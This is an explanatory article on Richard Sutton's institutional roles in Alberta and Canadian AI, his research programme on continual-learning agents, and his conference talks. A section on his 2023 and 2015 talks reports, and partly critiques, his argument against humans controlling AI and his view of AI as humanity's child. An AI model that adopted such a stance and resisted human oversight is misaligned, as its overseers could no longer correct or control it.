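# Richard Sutton's role at Amii and in Canadian AI

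## What is Amii, and what has Sutton done there?

Richard Sutton is an American-born Canadian computer scientist who has taught at the University of Alberta in Edmonton since 2003. With Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor, he founded modern reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work. Sutton is also Chief Scientific Advisor of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a non-profit in Edmonton and one of Canada's three national AI institutes. Through Amii he holds a federally funded research post, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

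In reinforcement learning, a cleaning robot could learn to find its charger before its battery runs out. The robot is the agent, meaning a system that observes, acts and pursues a goal over time. At a certain doorway it can turn left or right, and each turn is an action. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the charger and 0 if its battery runs out. Nobody tells it which way to go. It keeps an estimate of the reward that usually follows each turn, and after every trip it shifts the estimate for the turn it took a little towards the reward it received. Suppose the estimate for "left" is 0.5 and a left turn ends at the charger. If the robot corrects a tenth of the error each time, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. After enough trips, the two estimates differ and the robot mostly takes the better turn. It still has to try the other turn occasionally in case the charger has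 been moved.

Temporal-difference learning, Sutton and Barto's best-known contribution, lets the robot learn before the trip ends by using later predictions to correct earlier ones. If the left turn leads into a corridor that the robot already rates at 0.9, it can move its estimate for "left" towards 0.9 as soon as it enters the corridor, before it knows whether it will reach the charger.

In a 2017 interview quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton described it as trial-and-error learning, driven by rewards, that happens "during normal interaction with the world". The last part matters most to him, because many other methods learn only during a training phase that ends before anyone uses the system. "I think of myself as a reinforcement learning agent," he told Snyder (2025) in *Edmonton AI pioneer Richard Sutton wins Turing Award*, giving the example of stubbing a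 toe and then walking differently.

### The institute and its money

Amii began in 2002, a year before Sutton started working in Alberta, when the provincial government and the University of Alberta set up the Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning. Hemmadi (2025) tells the centre's history in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta*, an article for the business news site The Logic. Local companies took little notice of the centre at first. Cameron Schuler, who ran it from 2010 to 2018, recalled that corporate Alberta "wasn't overly interested in AI at the time". Some graduates went to Silicon Valley as ordinary software engineers or left technology altogether.

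Around 2017, the centre took the name Amii, and the federal government picked it as one of three hubs for the new Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a programme to build up AI research and keep researchers in the country. The other two are Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Schuler said that by early 2017 about 175 companies were waiting to work with Amii.

The federal and provincial governments pay for much of this. (Sums here are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) The federal strategy started with $125 million in 2017, and a second phase added $443 million, according to BetaKit's *CIFAR appoints 8 new AI chairs*. Amii receives only part of this money, which is for the whole country. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the strategy with the three institutes. The federal, Alberta and Quebec governments fund CIFAR, as do private donors. Alberta helped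 found Amii and still supports it, and made a new grant in 2026.

Most of Amii's researchers are university professors, so the institute is a little hard to separate from the universities where they work. *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future* (Snyder and Hemmadi, 2023) calls it an offshoot of the University of Alberta, and in 2023 Amii put $30 million into recruiting 20 AI researchers to the university. Amii also has researchers in other provinces. In May 2026 CIFAR appointed or renewed 42 AI chairs across Canada, 32 of whom belong to Amii. According to CIFAR's list in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026), 24 of those 32 work at the University of Alberta and eight at universities in British Columbia, Saskatchewan and Ontario.

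### Adviser, chair-holder and chief executive

Sutton is Amii's Chief Scientific Advisor, though there is little evidence that the post carries much power. Amii's profile of him, *Richard S. Sutton*, lists it among his academic affiliations and mentions no budget or staff attached to it. His visible work at Amii is teaching and arguing about ideas. Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025) describes him hunched over in waiting areas with a student, picking at the student's ideas. He also started Tea Time Talks, a summer series of short lectures where students and researchers try out unfinished work and Sutton asks questions from the audience.

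Some of the post's value to Amii is surely prestige. Davidson (2025), writing for CIFAR in *Rich Sutton honoured with Turing Award for major contributions to AI*, notes that all three national institutes have a Turing laureate as chief scientific adviser. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the award earlier for work on neural networks, holds the same role at Vector.

Sutton probably became adviser between 2019 and June 2023. A 2019 speaker biography from the investment firm Canaccord Genuity calls him an Amii Fellow but doesn't mention the advisory title. By June 2023, the title appears in Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton*. The biography is weak evidence that he took the post after 2019, though, because it is short and its writer may have left the title out.

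CIFAR confirms that Sutton has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2021. His connection with CIFAR goes back to 2015, when he joined its Learning in Machines & Brains programme as an Associate Fellow. Each chair-holder belongs to one of the three institutes and receives five years of dedicated funding (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). The money supports the holder's research and the training of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and helps universities and institutes pay for faculty and their labs. A chair gives its holder no authority over Amii or other researchers.

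CIFAR renewed Sutton's chair on May 21, 2026, in a batch of 42. The 42 chairs share $24 million, an average of about $570,000 each, or some $114,000 a year over a full five-year term. CIFAR did not list individual amounts in its announcement. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* that the new terms run to 2031 and that the $24 million was the last of the $162.2 million CIFAR had for the programme. In July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes had asked Ottawa for another $186 million to extend the programme to 2036.

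Cam Linke, not Sutton, runs Amii as chief executive and speaks for it on recruitment and its work with industry. BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid "global war" for talent* reports that Linke sat down on stage with the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, on the day of the chairs announcement. Linke once studied under Sutton, so Sutton presumably gets a hearing when he wants one, but that doesn't give him control over Amii's budget or automatically make his opinions Amii policy.

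### From the 2003 move to DeepMind's Edmonton office

Sutton came to Edmonton in August 2003 after four years at AT&T's research laboratory in New Jersey. The field was in an AI winter, a period when jobs and funding become scarce. In a 2019 interview that The Canadian Encyclopedia summarises, he said he moved for the chance of a tenured professorship, the quality of the other people the university was hiring, and his distaste for American politics after the invasion of Iraq. He became a Canadian citizen in 2015.

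The university had Sutton launch a $6.75-million AI programme. He founded the Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence lab, and until 2018 he held a research chair with iCORE and its successor AITF, two provincial funding bodies. His federal chair came much later, so the province was the main backer of his work for most of his first fifteen years in Alberta.

Few people elsewhere wanted to work on reinforcement learning. Marc Bellemare, who left Montreal in 2007 for a doctorate in Edmonton, told Hemmadi that researchers knew it as "the discipline that doesn't work". By then Sutton and his colleagues had gathered about 30 people at what would become Amii, a large group for an unfashionable subject. Their graduates had few places to go, and several ended up at DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014 for roughly US$650 million. One of them was David Silver, whose doctorate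 Sutton had supervised and who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning work. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

Sutton had been talking with two colleagues, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, about closer ties with business. As he remembers the conversation, they already had world-class research, so why not "do some world-class company building?" In July 2017 DeepMind announced that it would open its first research office outside Britain in Edmonton, in collaboration with the university, and noted that nearly a dozen Alberta graduates already worked for it. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski led the office and split their time between the company, the university and Amii. Sutton also became head academic adviser to the Royal Bank of Canada's machine learning research group that year.

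The office opened with 10 people, grew to 27, and occupied half a floor of Amii's downtown building. Some groups worked under Sutton on the fundamentals of reinforcement learning, and others worked under Bowling on systems that could master more kinds of games. Projects that needed huge amounts of computing stayed in London, but the Edmonton researchers still had more computing power than a university lab, and colleagues who had finished their training. Sutton said of those years that when industry is good, "it kind of can't be beat."

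DeepMind closed the office in January 2023 and offered the staff places at its other sites. That month, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts. A Google spokesperson told Snyder and Hemmadi that Edmonton was the only office in a building the company did not own, which made it "more resource-intensive" than the others. That may well explain why DeepMind closed Edmonton and kept Montreal and Toronto. It is a slightly weak explanation on its own, because half a floor costs a company of Google's size so little. Linke offered another reason, but called it speculation. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, Google was rushing to catch up on large language models (systems that first learn to predict human text), and the Edmonton team did not work on them. The timing fits Linke's guess, but nobody at Google has confirmed it.

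Sutton seems to have become less positive about DeepMind. In 2021 he described his work there as "absolutely basic, fundamental research" and said that both DeepMind and Alphabet understood how long such work takes. In 2025 he told Hemmadi that he had never persuaded the firm's senior leaders to focus on systems that keep learning, and that careful research was difficult in a company so busy with "the hype and the buzz". He added that he thought better outside the company.

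### After DeepMind

The closure could have led Sutton to leave Alberta. In November 2021, he had told The Logic that the DeepMind office and his roots in Edmonton were among the things that kept him there. But within days of the announcement, he wrote that all three leaders would stay in the province, and he told The Logic that leaving was "really worse for them than it is for us". The Logic (2023) reported that by February 1 he had confirmed he was leaving Google and wanted to run a small independent research organization in Alberta.

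That body became the Openmind Research Institute, a non-profit in Edmonton. Sutton presented the idea in May 2023 at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference. He planned it with two former DeepMind colleagues, Joseph Modayil and Melanie Marvin, as a network of researchers who are funded by donations, publish openly and do not treat their results as intellectual property. The institute aims to carry out the Alberta Plan, the research programme that Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski published in 2022.

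Openmind started work that November with a weekend retreat in Banff. It had $4.8 million from Huawei Canada, according to a press report reposted on the blog China Watch Canada (2023). The same report noted that Ottawa had by then restricted the Chinese company's dealings with publicly funded universities. Openmind is separate from the university, which fits Sutton's stated aim of sparing young researchers the pressures of academia and industry, and presumably also made Huawei's gift simpler.

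In September 2023 Sutton also took a job at Keen Technologies, which the video-game programmer John Carmack had founded to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of a human mind. Keen is based in Dallas. When Amii announced the partnership, it described a globally distributed team with its base there, and Snyder called the company "Dallas-based" in 2025. Some accounts place Keen in Edmonton, perhaps because Sutton stayed in Alberta.

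On March 5, 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery gave Sutton and Barto the Turing Award for the ideas, mathematics and algorithms they had developed in a series of papers from the 1980s onwards. Their 1998 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, is still the standard one. The award carries US$1 million, funded by Google, which had closed Sutton's office two years before. The university and Amii held a joint press event at Amii's premises on Jasper Avenue, where Sutton appeared with Linke and the university's president. In its press release, *U of A computing science professor & Amii fellow wins 'Nobel Prize'*, the university credited Sutton with helping to turn the province into a world-renowned AI hub.

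On July 13, 2026, Sutton announced that he was leaving Keen to found a start-up, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed, who had been his doctoral student before also working at Keen. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Javed recalled that he never formally asked Sutton to supervise him, but that they collaborated on a project that went well and turned it into a thesis proposal after six months. The parting from Carmack looks friendly. Sutton praised him and wrote that he and Javed had "broken away" to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning while running on very little power. Javed said the lab would start small and grow slowly to "a handful or two or three".

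Only Sutton's job at Keen ended with this move. He remains a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta, a principal investigator in the lab he founded there, and Amii's Chief Scientific Advisor. He announced Oak Lab two months into the new term of his CIFAR chair. Amii's online profile of him predates the move and still lists him at Keen.

Toronto is the more likely location of Oak Lab for now, but the evidence is one short news item, The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, names no city. The Canadian technology site BetaKit filed that story under Edmonton and Alberta, but this may only reflect where Sutton lives.

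## Why does Sutton present Alberta as a place to study learning agents?

Sutton publicly praised Edmonton's AI research in his 2018 closing keynote at AccelerateAB, an Alberta conference attended mostly by technology entrepreneurs. Local blogger mastermaq (2018) reported in *Edmonton is a world leader in the science of artificial intelligence* that Sutton opened with the tension between ambition and humility. He told the audience, "I think you should say whatever strong thing is true," and then said, "Edmonton is a world leader in the science of AI." He stressed the word "science" and admitted that the city lagged in applications.

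As evidence, Sutton cited DeepMind's recent choice of Edmonton for a research office and the University of Alberta's place as second in the world for AI and machine learning on CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by research output. He mentioned learning agents only indirectly, complaining that "current models are learned, but they don't learn" and naming planning with a learned model as a key challenge. Both points became central to the research plan he published four years later.

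His clearest later statement is in Edify's magazine profile *The Power of Positive Reinforcement* (2025). He said that if reinforcement learning turns out to be essential to AI, the University of Alberta will lead the field "far more than any other place", and "we're the ones to do it or to fail to do it". When Kennedy-Glans (2023), in *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind*, asked whether he would stay in Alberta, the reasons he gave had little to do with research. He told her that people say Edmonton is "sticky" and that "people pull together".

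Sutton has rarely argued outright that Alberta is the place to study learning agents. Alberta's link to this research comes mainly from the Alberta Plan and the group he built. After DeepMind closed its Edmonton office, he told Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind*, that he felt "released" to concentrate on the plan.

### The Alberta Plan

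*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out five to ten years of basic research towards an agent that learns for as long as it runs. In a talk covered by Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), Sutton called the plan "a direct run at this great prize", meaning an understanding of intelligence. The plan is named after the province where the three researchers work. None of its twelve steps requires a lab in Edmonton, and they invite like-minded researchers anywhere to join.

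The agent has four parts, which the robot looking for its charger can illustrate:

- **Perception** combines the latest sensor readings with a summary of the past to give the robot's current state, such as "at the doorway, battery a third full".
- **Reactive policies** pick an action for that state, here a left or a right turn.
- **Value functions** estimate how much reward will follow from the state.
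- **The transition model** predicts where an action leads, for instance that a left turn ends in the corridor.

A transition model lets the robot plan. The robot tries turns in the model, judges the imagined results with its value functions, and adjusts its policy without using battery power on real trips. Planning runs in the background when computing time is available, while the other three parts must run on every time step.

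Sutton and his co-authors follow a rule they call temporal uniformity, which means the agent runs the same algorithms at every moment. It has no special training period, so if it learns at all, it learns on every step. They also give low priority to human-labelled data and built-in human knowledge, because they think methods that rely on these usually don't improve as computers get faster.

All this rests on the idea that the world is vastly more complex than the agent, which Javed and Sutton named the big world hypothesis in 2024. An agent can't store the right answer to every situation, so it relies on approximations. An approximation that works in one part of a building may work poorly in the next, so the agent has to keep revising it even if the building never changes.

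Not everyone accepts this. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts it with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. If that hypothesis holds, an agent trained in a rich enough range of simulated worlds should converge on the process that generates reality, and could work in the real world immediately. Continual learning would be much less important, and so would a good part of the Alberta Plan.

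### When the charger moves

The case for continual learning is easiest to see when the task changes. Suppose the robot has turned left 1,000 times and reached its charger on 900 of those trips. Its estimate for "left" is 0.9 and its estimate for "right" is 0.2. Then somebody moves the charger to the right, so every left turn now earns 0. If we ignore the robot's occasional experiments, how long does it take to switch to turning right?

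| How the robot learns | Failed left turns before it switches |
|---|---|
| It stopped learning after training | It never switches |
| It averages all its left turns equally | About 3,500 (900 ÷ 4,500 = 0.2) |
| It corrects a tenth of each error | 15 (0.9 × 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.19) |
| It corrects half of each error | 3 (0.9 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.11) |

Correcting half of each error looks best here, but it can make the robot overreact to chance failures. Before the charger moved, one left turn in ten failed anyway, and three failures in a row would have sent this robot the wrong way.

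The fraction is called the step size, and setting it well is the subject of the plan's first step. Engineers usually pick one step size by hand for the whole system. Sutton and his co-authors want the agent to learn a separate one for each input, or feature. In simplified form, their rule is

new wᵢ = wᵢ + αᵢ × (y* − y) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is the weight the agent puts on it, y is the agent's prediction, y* is the correct answer and αᵢ is the step size for that feature. A relevant feature should end up with a large αᵢ and an irrelevant one with a small αᵢ. The popular training methods may not be up to this. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that reinforcement learning systems should go on learning in use, cites a 2024 result by Degris and colleagues that two of them, Adam and RMSProp, were unsuited to adapting step sizes even in a simple continual problem.

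In step 2 the agent builds new features out of old ones with fixed resources, so it must also decide which to discard. Steps 3 and 4 extend this to predicting signals over time and to choosing actions. Steps 5 and 6 deal with tasks that never end, where the agent aims for the highest average reward. Step 7 adds planning, and step 8 is a first complete prototype, whose model looks only one action ahead. In step 9 the agent chooses which imagined situations to plan for first. In steps 10 and 11 it sets itself subtasks and learns to think in longer stretches of behaviour, and in step 12 it amplifies the abilities of a person or another agent.

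In September 2025, three years after the plan came out, Hemmadi reported that Sutton was working on step one. This is less slow than it sounds, because Sutton and his coauthors deliberately put hard problems first, in their simplest form, and expected people to work on several steps at once. Still, more than four years have now passed since the plan came out, and the shorter end of "five to ten years" looks optimistic.

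### Loss of plasticity

Part of the difficulty is that standard neural networks are bad at learning indefinitely. A University of Alberta team that included Sutton demonstrated this systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2024). The team paired classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. They trained one network on the tasks in order, using some of the pictures in each pair for training and others for testing.

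The tasks were about equally hard throughout, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning. On early tasks it got up to 88% of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, it did no better than a linear network, a very simple kind of learner. The researchers averaged their results over 30 runs and found the same pattern across many network designs and settings. They call this decline loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, a better-known problem in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

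They also tested an agent, a simulated ant-like robot that earned reward for moving forward efficiently. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps, so the ant had to relearn how to walk. With a standard algorithm, PPO, it did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. More surprisingly, it also failed when they held the friction constant. It improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every episode. Even when the floor stays the same, an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and so does the data it receives.

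Most units in the failing networks had gone dormant. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at every step, and it largely preserved the networks' ability to learn. The team concluded that sustained learning needs a random component, a slightly stronger claim than their ImageNet results support. With L2 regularization, a common method that only pulls a network's weights towards zero, performance on ImageNet kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The method did less well on the ant, where it made the weights too small for the robot to commit to good behaviour.

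Two papers from 2026 tested how widely the finding applies. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* argues that the abrupt task switches in most experiments may be unrealistic, and finds that blending each task gradually into the next greatly reduces the loss of plasticity. This makes the ImageNet result a weaker guide to real use, but it doesn't explain why the ant failed on an unchanging floor.

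The other paper studied language models, which the *Nature* team had said were too expensive to study systematically. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, excluding the vocabulary table). Each model read 5 billion tokens, or word pieces, in each of eight languages, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, the researchers copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight.

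At first, most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because the other languages helped. Then all of them got worse. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model began to decline after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, so size alone will probably not prevent the problem. Plasticity loss also occurred without switching between languages, which suggests that abrupt change is not the whole cause. But even the largest model tested is tiny by current standards, so extending the trend to leading systems is a big extrapolation.

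Sutton is more confident than these papers warrant. Sequoia Capital reports that he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* experiments tested the ability to learn new things, so they provide little evidence for a claim about remembering old ones.

### OaK and the 20-watt agent

Sutton's design for the whole agent is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, which grew out of step 11 of the Alberta Plan. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as "follow the wall until you reach a door". Knowledge is what the agent learns about where its options lead. At a 2026 conference in Shanghai, Sutton gave an example of a question an agent should be able to answer using its model, "If I take this job, will I be happy?" An agent might answer it by planning in large jumps, but could never do so if it had to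 imagine every muscle movement between now and next year.

In the abstract for his NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton lists three distinctive properties of the design: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. It creates them in five stages. Suppose the cleaning robot detects that being near a wall socket often comes before reward. First, it constructs a feature for "near a socket". Second, it sets itself the subtask of getting near one. Third, it learns, by trial and error, an option that does so. Fourth, it learns a model of that option, including where the robot ends up and how much reward it collects on the way. Fifth, it plans with the model, treating "go to a socket" as a single move. If the option never proves useful in planning, the agent deletes it and builds another from a different feature.

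Only parts of this agent exist. Options go back to work that Sutton and two colleagues published in 1999, and continual backpropagation has worked on modest networks. When Sutton presented OaK at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, held at his own university, he graded his progress on each of its eight processes. According to the blogger galtay, the grades ranged from "seems done" to having lots of ideas but no specific proposal. Some processes could not be finished unless someone solved continual deep learning, the problem that the *Nature* paper had documented. In Shanghai, Sutton said that he could not build OaK yet and that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to Hu (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

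Oak Lab has an even more ambitious target, an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. That averages 20 trillionths of a joule per parameter per second for acting, learning and planning together. The lab intends to reach this target partly by having the agent learn from each moment of experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data.

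The lab's first research post, described in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, is about telling useful signals from noise. Standard training attributes an error to all of a network's parameters, so the network learns noise along with the real pattern. The lab's method, NetworkIDBD, extends an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992 and assigns credit only to signals that help prediction. In the lab's own tests, it learned the pattern where noise prevented standard training from doing so. This work is recognisably a return to step one of the Alberta Plan. It is real progress on one component, but so far it provides little evidence about whether the 20-watt agent is possible.

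### How well does the claim about Alberta hold up?

Rankings no longer support Sutton's case as clearly as they did in 2018. Ngo (2026) reports in *Which Asian university is the world's second-best for AI?* that CSRankings now places an Asian university second for AI. Other rankings differ widely on Alberta. ShanghaiRanking's *University of Alberta* lists it fifth in the world for AI, while U.S. News ranked it first in Canada but 53rd worldwide in 2025. Amii's *A Shared Success* (2025) cites the U.S. News result as validation that Alberta is "leading" the global stage, though 53rd place gives that claim little support.

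None of these tables separately ranks reinforcement learning, the field in which Sutton now claims the lead. Where researchers and companies chose to go is better evidence. Marc Bellemare, who moved from Montreal in 2007, told Hemmadi that Alberta was "the best place in the world" for the subject. When DeepMind opened its Edmonton office, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called the city "the obvious choice" in Amii's *UAlberta Expertise Brings DeepMind Lab to Edmonton*. But he described the city as Sutton's base and said that Sutton had been the company's first adviser. DeepMind came largely for Sutton and the people around him, so its choice was a weaker endorsement of the city than Sutton suggested in 2018.

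DeepMind's departure counts against Edmonton less than one might expect, because almost all of the former staff were still in the city in September 2025. By then, two start-ups that some of them had helped to found together employed more people than the DeepMind office ever had.

Artificial Agency, founded in March 2023, makes AI tools for video games, including characters that can hold unscripted conversations. Two of its founders, Brian Tanner and Alex Kearney, are former Sutton students, according to Edify. By the time of Hemmadi's article, it had 25 employees and US$16 million in venture funding. Two of the founders had left, one of them for DeepMind in Montreal. RL Core Technologies followed in October 2023 and had raised US$5.79 million. Its software runs water treatment plants, reduces their use of power and chemicals, and keeps adapting as conditions change. One founder, Adam White,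 studied under Sutton, and another, Martha White, is a professor at the university.

RL Core is closer to Sutton's programme than Artificial Agency, because its product is an agent that learns in a changing world, while Artificial Agency combines agents with generative AI. The two companies partly answer his complaint about applications, but they are small, and Martha White herself calls Edmonton "an underdog" among Canadian technology clusters. Some of the research also moved elsewhere. Hernandez-Garcia, second author of the *Nature* paper, published his language-model study from Zyphra, a San Francisco company.

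The provincial government makes the broadest claims. On July 9, 2026, it announced $50 million for Amii over five years. Alberta had given the institute about $100 million since 2002, so the grant more than doubles its average yearly funding from the province. In the Government of Alberta's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work* (2026), the technology minister, Nate Glubish, named Sutton and his Turing Award as proof that the province's "early bet paid off", and called the money "a vote of confidence in that team".

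Most of the money, though, is intended to improve public services and health care, prepare the workforce for AI, and increase the use of AI by Alberta companies. It comes from five ministries: $15 million each from technology and advanced education, $10 million from social services, and $5 million each from health and schools. Cole (2026) points out in *Alberta to invest $50 million into Amii over five years* that the province did not specify the applications. The province's announcement sets aside no amount for basic research on learning agents, though some of the money may still reach such work through Amii or the university.

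The province also wants the intellectual property it funds to be owned and commercialised in Alberta, because Canadian start-ups often move abroad. Sutton's non-profit, Openmind, instead gives its results away.

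## What has Sutton told audiences at Upper Bound?

Amii's annual conference, Upper Bound, began in May 2022 as AI Week, which marked 20 years of AI research at the University of Alberta. It took its present name in 2023, when it moved to the Edmonton Convention Centre. Amii's *Upper Bound* puts attendance at 475 in 2022, over 3,000 in 2023, over 5,000 in 2024, over 7,200 in 2025 and over 11,000 in 2026. Some of this growth reflects what Amii counts, since the 2022 figure covers people who came to its own offices, whereas the 2026 figure includes community-run events and school programmes (Amii, 2026).

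Sutton gave major talks at Upper Bound in 2022, 2023 and 2025. It is unclear whether he spoke in 2024 or 2026, because Amii's history of the conference doesn't list speakers. The 2026 programme included sessions on reinforcement learning, his field. In Amii's *Upper Bound Diary* (2026), the institute's science communicator describes picking those sessions first when planning what to see.

### 2022: what Alberta should strive for

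Amii's *AI Week Unites Global Community* (2022) announced that Sutton would give a keynote on future research directions. When asked what Alberta should strive for in an age of AI, he answered that it should try to understand intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence. Amii quotes him as saying that success would be "comparable in significance to the rise of human life on Earth".

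Sutton had held this aim for years, and it is not particular to Alberta. Some of the keynote's wording comes almost unchanged from his slides for *Creating Human-level AI*, which he showed at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. In them, he compared achieving the aim to the discovery of DNA, Darwin's theory of evolution and the splitting of the atom, and noted that the last led to both atomic power and atomic bombs. He gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving.

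Such forecasts are unreliable. Another of the 2015 slides extended the trend in computer Go and projected a machine world champion in 2025, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 14 months after the talk.

In saying "or become," Sutton allowed that people might turn themselves into the more intelligent beings, so his question was about people as well as machines. He presented the Alberta Plan three months after the keynote.

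### 2023: tools, agents and children

In his closing keynote on May 26, 2023, Sutton compared the stories that people tell about AI. He lists the talk on his website as "AI Narratives", which describes it better than "Insights Into Intelligence", the title that Amii's *Upper Bound 2023* (2023) gives the recording.

Sutton preferred to think of AI as humanity's child. Taproot Edmonton reports him saying that AI might "teach us something fundamental", as parents expect their children to do. He thought it was wrong to conclude that humans must control AI so that it serves only human interests. The Korean blogger fishpoint, in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, summarises the story behind that conclusion. In this story, strong tribes have enslaved or slaughtered weaker ones throughout history, so people are wary of strangers and now see AI as a stronger tribe on its way.

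He also divided AI into two kinds. Tool AI, such as ChatGPT or the protein-structure system AlphaFold, is powerful only when a person uses it. Agent AI learns from experience, adapts and overcomes obstacles by itself. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin had described an early example of agent AI in his keynote that week, GT Sophy, which learned by reinforcement learning to outrace human players in the video game Gran Turismo.

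Sutton rejected the common fear that tools would evolve into agents on their own. "Tool AI is not Agent AI, and can't become it," he said, adding that building an agent "takes a lot of work". His remark about the work has held up better than his claim that tools can't become agents. Companies have since deliberately turned language models into systems that operate computers and write software. Sutton could answer that these systems still don't learn from experience while people use them, which his definition of an agent requires. But they clearly do more than wait for a person to use them, and the distinction between tool and agent now looks much less clear than it did in 2023.

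The distinction is also less reassuring than it first seems. Even if tools never become agents by accident, Sutton wants people to build agents on purpose, and an agent that pursues its own goals is exactly what worries those who fear extinction. According to Taproot, he answered them mostly with a prediction that the future won't be a utopia, but "mostly good things" will happen, as they do now. The comparison with children only partly supports this, because human children inherit their parents' biology and grow up among people who love them, and neither has to be true of an AI.

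Sutton argued more fully against control in his 2015 slides. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He concluded that slavery is adversarial, and that "if we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries." This is a good argument against building an AI with one set of goals and then forcing it to serve another, but a weaker one against alignment research, which tries to give an AI goals that fit with human ones from the start. An AI that wanted to help people wouldn't be a slave under Sutton's definition, though whether anyone can reliably build one is a separate problem.

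### 2025: the era of experience

On May 22, 2025, two months after winning the Turing Award, Sutton spoke at Upper Bound again, in a talk called "The Era of Experience & The Age of Design". According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), the talk drew on a new paper he had written with his former student David Silver. Amii's *World’s Leading AI Minds Gather in Edmonton for Upper Bound May 20-23* (2025) lists him alongside John Carmack, then his employer at Keen.

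Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, start their argument from the claim that AI is approaching the limits of what it can learn from human data. LLMs gained great range by learning from an enormous stock of human writing. As Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, relates, Silver and Sutton credit a single model with writing poetry, solving physics problems and summarising legal documents. But people produce good new writing slowly, and a system that only imitates them has no obvious way to learn what nobody has yet worked out.

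Their solution is for agents to make their own data by acting. A programming agent can write some code, run it, read the error message and try again. Each attempt produces information that didn't exist before. The data also improves as the agent does, because a better programmer attempts harder programs and meets more interesting errors. VentureBeat points out that such agents used to be confined to narrow settings such as board games but can now use ordinary computer interfaces, which gives them far more to learn from.

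This differs from synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model or simulator. In a later interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Khurram Javed called synthetic data "a big mistake". Their objection follows from their big world hypothesis, because an agent acting in the real world can encounter things its designers never thought to simulate.

The last part of the argument is about rewards, because experience is of little use to an agent that can't tell good results from bad ones. Companies often train LLMs on human ratings of their answers. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from what happens in the world. Suppose an AI adviser can recommend one of two plans for sleeping better. People who read the plans rate plan A 8 out of 10 and plan B 4, because A sounds more sensible. When people try them, A adds 10 minutes of sleep a night and B adds 40. The adviser will recommend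 A if it learns from the ratings, but B if it learns from the results.

Rewards from the world can correct a rater's mistaken beliefs about what works, but the designer still has to decide which outcomes are worth wanting and what to measure. If the reward is only minutes asleep, the adviser may find that strong sedatives work best.

The paper places AI on the "threshold" of this era. Weeks after the Edmonton talk, Sutton told an audience at the National University of Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades. According to NUS News, he explained that most existing algorithms still can't learn continually or learn how to learn. Both statements can be true if the era starts with today's limited agents and superintelligence comes much later, but an audience that heard only that AI was on the threshold could easily expect faster progress than Sutton did.

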